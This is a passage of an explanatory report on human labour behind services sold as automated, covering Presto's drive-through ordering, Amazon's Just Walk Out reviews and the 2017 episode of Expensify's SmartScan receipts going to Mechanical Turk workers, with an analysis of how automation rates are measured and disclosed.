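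The old company had disclosed its use of remote workers in reports that US law requires of listed companies. Presto Phoenix is private, so outsiders mostly rely on its publicity. Its undated home page, *Drive-thru voice automation leader*, still advertises non-intervention rates of "up to 95%" but gives no automation rate.

Presto discloses more on its product page. It describes four ways of taking an order: remote agents lead, AI leads under constant supervision, AI leads and calls in an agent when something goes wrong, or AI works with no agents at all. It also lists automation rates separately from non-intervention rates, a distinction that investors in its predecessor had needed. It does not say how many orders each arrangement handles, so a restaurant described as using Presto's AI could have remote agents taking all of its orders, some of them or none.

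Presto's business has grown. The company said in January 2026 that it had handled millions of drive-through interactions the year before. In April it extended a trial with Dairy Queen to at least 25 franchisees, according to Customer Experience Dive, and Gupta acknowledged the human involvement when he praised the two companies' "smooth human-AI waltz". QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026) reports that Presto raised another $10 million in September to pay for further expansion, but does not give an automation rate.

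Other companies now publish figures that look similar but measure different things. Lazarus reports that Arc, a start-up, claims to get over 95% of orders right without help, and that it checks whether its AI finished each order with no human assistance of any kind. Checkers says that orders needing its crew's help have fallen by half since January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). At Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, mystery shoppers for a trade magazine's annual survey found that 40% of the orders AI took were completed without an employee stepping in, twice the previous year's share. The shoppers had no stake in the result, but they could not tell from the speaker whether someone abroad was typing in the order.

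## Amazon and Expensify: press reports, a worker's discovery and the companies' replies

Shoppers in Amazon's checkout-free stores also couldn't see what calculated their bills. In April 2024, many people came to believe that a thousand workers in India did it by watching shoppers live on camera. There appear to be no criminal charges or regulator's findings over the system, Just Walk Out, so the evidence consists of press reports and Amazon's replies.

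### How Just Walk Out charges a shopper

Amazon's Just Walk Out replaces the checkout with cameras, weight sensors and software. Shoppers present a means of payment at the entrance, such as a bank card or an app code, and the system assigns each of them a temporary number to track them through the store. Amazon (2024) explained in a company post that when a shopper touches a product on the shelf, machine learning algorithms add the right item to that shopper's virtual cart. The number expires when the shopper leaves, and a receipt arrives later.

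The hard part is deciding who took what. Two people may reach for the same shelf, or one person may pick up two packs of deli meat in one hand, an example from the trade publication Payments Dive. The software assigns a confidence level to each decision, and Amazon can send the doubtful ones to a person. The customer has already left, so that person has time to watch a recording before Amazon sends the receipt.

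### What 700 reviews per 1,000 sales means

In May 2023 The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on Just Walk Out as of mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train the model and double-checked some transactions. The Information also reported about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Amazon disputed the headcount but confirmed that its staff did both kinds of work.

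The 70% figure refers to human reviews, which are not the same as sales rung up by hand. A worker may label a video days after the customer has paid, which has no effect on the bill. One complicated visit may need several reviews. A reviewer who checks a bill before it goes out may only confirm the software's result, whereas a cashier works out the whole bill.

If a store has 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, its automation rate depends on how many bills reviewers check before they go out. If reviewers check 40 separate bills before they go out, and the other 660 reviews are labelling done after customers have their receipts, the automation rate is 96%. If all 700 reviews are checks on separate bills before they go out, the rate is 30%.

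The target is some evidence that the reviews were more than optional practice material. If they had been optional, Amazon could have met its target simply by labelling less. It was instead doing at least fourteen times as many reviews as it had targeted, which suggests that the system still needed them, either to get bills right or to learn how to handle unfamiliar stores.

### The story's return in 2024

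Few people noticed the report when it came out. In early April 2024, Amazon's head of grocery stores, Tony Hoggett, told The Information that the company was removing Just Walk Out from its Amazon Fresh supermarkets in the US. Gizmodo covered the news and added that the system had "relied on more than 1,000 people in India watching and labeling videos". A snippet of that article went viral, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024).

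Gizmodo's wording was fairly close to the original report. Later versions described the workers as remote cashiers who followed shoppers in real time. Theo Wayt of The Information called the episode a telling example of how online media distort information. As with Builder.ai's "700 engineers", the workers existed, but later accounts misdescribed their job. The figures were also nearly two years old by then, and they described a system that Amazon was still training for large supermarkets.

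Dilip Kumar, one of the inventors of Just Walk Out, attributed Amazon's decision to give up the system to shoppers' needs and cost in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024), though readers could easily have concluded that the AI had never worked. People doing a weekly shop wanted to see a running total and know whether their coupons had applied, which Just Walk Out could not show them. Amazon's Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen, could show both and cost less. The cost of Just Walk Out depends on the floor area it covers, so large supermarkets are the most expensive place to use it.

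An Amazon spokesman added that the company was changing the layout and products of its Fresh stores, which would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. Retraining usually needs newly labelled video, so human work may well have added to the cost of using the system in supermarkets, although Amazon did not give that as a reason.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon answered the viral story on 17 April 2024, in its company post and in Kumar's interview. In the post, Amazon said it was "untrue" that the system relied on people watching remotely. It said that staff label real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the models, but that they "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts" because the algorithms do that. It added that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system has to be accurate.

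Kumar told Del Rey that staff also review a small share of visits before the customer gets a receipt, partly to audit the system and partly because its confidence in those cases is low. He said the "vast majority" of receipts go out automatically but refused to say what percentage staff review.

Asked about the 700 reviews, Kumar said Amazon had labelled "a significant portion" of early transactions in its large stores, but not while the system was producing the receipts. He then said the number was "probably a combination" and that 700 "sounds high".

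The two replies are compatible, but someone who read only the post would not learn that people check some bills before customers receive them. This is consistent with the denial about live video, because a worker can correct a bill from a recording made ten minutes earlier. By using the word "combination", Kumar also seems to concede that some of the 700 reviews were checks of this kind. The viral story was badly wrong if only 40 of them were, but if 600 were, its main error was about the live video.

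The number of workers in India, the accuracy of the 700 figure and its division between labelling and checking remain in dispute, and Amazon has published no data that would settle them. It chose not to correct The Information's numbers by releasing better ones, though companies often keep operating data private for commercial reasons.

By Kumar's account, Just Walk Out in 2024 was an ordinary system with a human in the loop, and no public reporting contradicts him for that year. The accusation of AI-washing is also weak, because Amazon had not advertised an automation rate that the reviews could disprove. An executive compared the technology to "magic" in a September 2023 press release, but investors and retailers could hardly have taken this as a measure of automation. Before the first Amazon Go convenience store opened to the public, Del Rey had already reported that people worked behind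 the scenes.

### Just Walk Out in 2026

Amazon has since given up the stores it built the system for. According to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*, the company announced in January 2026 that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. The last day for most of them would be 1 February, with a later date in California. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them on a large scale.

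The technology has done better when sold to other businesses. It was running in more than 140 third-party locations in April 2024 and in more than 360, across five countries, by 2026. Most are places where people buy a few things in a hurry, such as stadiums, airports and hospitals. Amazon also uses it in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses. Fortune (2026) considers the sale of the technology to other businesses a success that came out of the failed Go stores. New sites were still opening in September, when VendingMarketWatch reported on one at a college in Washington state.

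This growth is good evidence that retailers find the service worth paying for, but it shows little about how much of the work is automated. A stadium that buys the service from Amazon sees shorter queues and higher sales whether people or software check the bills. Amazon did not say what share of purchases people reviewed when it announced the closures.

### Rochelle LaPlante's discovery

The accusation against Expensify started with a worker who had seen the work herself. Expensify's SmartScan feature reads a photograph of a receipt and fills in the merchant, date and amount on an expense claim. In 2017 the company's website said that if the software could not read a receipt, one of its "secure technicians" would review it. Expensify had therefore disclosed that people might see receipts, but not that they might be strangers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

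Rochelle LaPlante, who worked on Mechanical Turk and helped run a forum for its workers, opened one of Expensify's tasks over the Thanksgiving holiday. On 23 November she wrote on Twitter that she was looking at a stranger's Uber receipt, which showed the passenger's full name and the pick-up and drop-off addresses. She told The Outline (2017) that she had seen the tasks listed for several months without opening one, and that they paid 10 to 12 cents for six receipts, or about 2 cents each.

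Her screenshots, which she gave to Quartz, included an invoice from a hotel in Riyadh with the guest's name, bank account number and itemised spending, mostly at the bar. Another Twitter user described boarding passes, medical receipts and signatures. This unusually direct evidence proves that people outside the company could read customers' receipts, but it doesn't show how many they read or how often SmartScan needed human help.

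### Expensify's account

David Barrett, Expensify's founder and chief executive, replied in two blog posts. He acknowledged that the company had used Mechanical Turk workers from 2009 and had replaced them in 2012 with its own private workforce of transcribers. It returned to the marketplace in 2017, he wrote, to test a feature called Private SmartScan, which would let large customers hire their own transcribers through Mechanical Turk and so control who read their receipts. (The privacy feature was, in other words, a way of choosing the people.)

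Barrett later gave The Verge a timetable, which Big Tech Question's *Who is reading your Expensify receipts?* (2017) summarises. The test began on 20 September with receipts from Expensify's own employees. On 15 November the company started using Mechanical Turk for 10% of the non-paying users' receipts that needed human review, but only its own staff could open them. On 22 November it opened the tasks to every worker on the marketplace, and LaPlante posted her message the next day. Business Insider also reports that this open period lasted only 24 hours.

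The September test may explain why LaPlante had seen the tasks earlier. Expensify said that nobody had seen users' data without first accepting a binding confidentiality agreement, but Big Tech Question found that people could view receipts without signing in to Mechanical Turk. It also found signs of thousands of receipts going back to at least September. When it asked Expensify whose they were, the company did not answer.

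Reports of how many users this affected differ by a factor of ten. Quartz quotes Barrett as writing that the receipts belonged to "less than 0.00004% of users", none of whom were paying customers. ConsumerAffairs' *Software company Expensify admits to outsourcing work containing sensitive data* gives the share as 0.0004%. Expensify had about 4.5 million users, so the first figure means fewer than two people and the second means 18.

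Barrett's original post would settle which figure is right, but Expensify deleted it. Answering the question *Why was the Amazon Mechanical Turk blog post deleted?* in a customer forum, employee Sheena Trepanier said that the company had dropped the project and that the post was making people think it still used Mechanical Turk. Barrett more likely wrote the lower figure, because Quartz quotes him directly. That figure also fits better with his statement to The Verge that the hundreds of receipts open to all workers came from three people, or about 0.00007% of users.

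Both percentages probably count only users whose receipts were open to the whole marketplace, not those whose receipts went to Expensify's own transcribers, who had been doing this work since 2012. The company did not say how many receipts those transcribers read, so SmartScan's automation rate in 2017 is unknown.

### Is the human a "technical detail"?

Critics called it disingenuous to describe SmartScan as automated when people often did the reading. Barrett told Business Insider that "automated" meant users did not have to enter the information themselves, and he regarded the use of human workers as a "technical detail".

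This has some merit, because someone filing expenses wants to avoid typing, and the date on the claim is the same whether a program or a person copied it. Customers also did not have to wait around for the result. An older help page, Expensify's *How-to*, told them to put the phone back in their pocket because most scans finished within an hour.

But Barrett's definition is so broad that it covers almost any service, even one that has automated nothing. Nate's shoppers only had to tap once, so its app would count as fully automated even in the months when, according to the SEC, contractors typed in virtually every order. Presto's non-intervention rate had the same problem, because it left out workers who were not in the restaurant.

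It also matters to customers whether a person or a program reads their receipts, even if the result is the same. A stranger might have a use for a hotel guest's bank account number, unlike a program that extracts it. LaPlante's screenshots refute the claim by Ryan Schaffer, then Expensify's director of strategy and marketing, that a receipt shows nothing that could identify its owner, only "a date, merchant, and amount". Barrett went further than Schaffer and called receipts "literally garbage". He added that anyone worried about a transcriber reading their Uber receipt should worry more about getting into a stranger's car.

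The comparison is poor because a passenger knows about the driver and chooses to get in. Many of Expensify's users did not know about the transcribers, and some had little choice, because employers usually pick the expense software even though the names and addresses on the receipts are their employees'. The Outline made a similar objection to Private SmartScan, which protected staff only if their employer enrolled and paid extra. One employer who paid for Expensify wrote in Adventures in OSS's *Update on Expensify* that he had told his staff to stop using SmartScan and would leave the service by the end of the year.

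Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk somewhat, since a worker who breaks one may lose the job or face a lawsuit. But Neal O'Farrell, a security consultant, told ConsumerAffairs that "policy is not protection," because workers can be careless or dishonest and hackers can break into their computers. Nobody appears to have shown that a Mechanical Turk worker misused an Expensify receipt, so the harm established by the evidence is exposure without consent.

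*A Tale of Two Communities* (Pei, Likhtenshteyn and Yue, 2023) later surveyed 56 people who used receipt-scanning apps and 52 who did not. Of the users, 80.4% had strong concerns about anonymous people having access to sensitive information on their receipts, as did 92.3% of the non-users. Users were also more likely than non-users to believe that the app itself extracted the information and that no outsider would see it.

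The researchers then surveyed 102 Mechanical Turk workers. Only 11.8% were comfortable with having their own receipts transcribed by other workers if the receipts contained sensitive information, although 44.1% transcribed such receipts for other people at least once a month.

The samples are small, and the app users came from Reddit and Craigslist, so the percentages may not hold for Expensify's customers. People also tend to express more concern about privacy in surveys than they show in their behavior. The questions were about anonymous strangers, so the results apply better to the Mechanical Turk trial than to Expensify's private workforce. Still, if most users would object to an arrangement once they learned of it, a company can't reasonably treat it as a technical detail.

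The same problem exists in a milder form at Amazon, where reviewers work with footage of real shoppers. These reviewers are Amazon's own staff, and the company says Just Walk Out collects no biometric information and follows each customer only by a temporary number.

### Expensify's recent statements

In a February 2025 letter to shareholders, part of the company's annual results (Expensify, 2025), Barrett said that Expensify had "virtually eliminated human intervention in the SmartScan process". He said a new AI model read receipts faster and more accurately at 25% of the cost, and he listed SmartScan among the systems that had "previously required large teams of human agents".

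This is the company's clearest admission that people had been a substantial part of SmartScan, and it came more than seven years after LaPlante's discovery. It also weakens the "technical detail" defence, at least for investors, who would care about a change that cut the cost by three quarters. The letter gives no automation rate for before or after the change, and at a company with 15 million users, the exceptions allowed by "virtually" could amount to many receipts.

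Expensify's help pages fit the claim that it no longer uses most of its transcribers. According to *Troubleshoot SmartScan Issues*, a scan now usually takes a few seconds, too little time for a person to be reading most receipts. If the software cannot read the date or the total, the customer gets a message to "enter details manually". In 2017 such a receipt would have gone to a technician. Barrett defined a process as automated if the customer does not have to type, so by his definition SmartScan has become less automated for these receipts since AI replaced the transcribers.

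Barrett did not mention human receipt review in Expensify's results letter of February 2026, though he complained about a market in which "every if/then statement is promoted as AI". The company does tell customers that when a question is especially complex, its staff review the answer from Concierge, its AI assistant, before the customer sees it.
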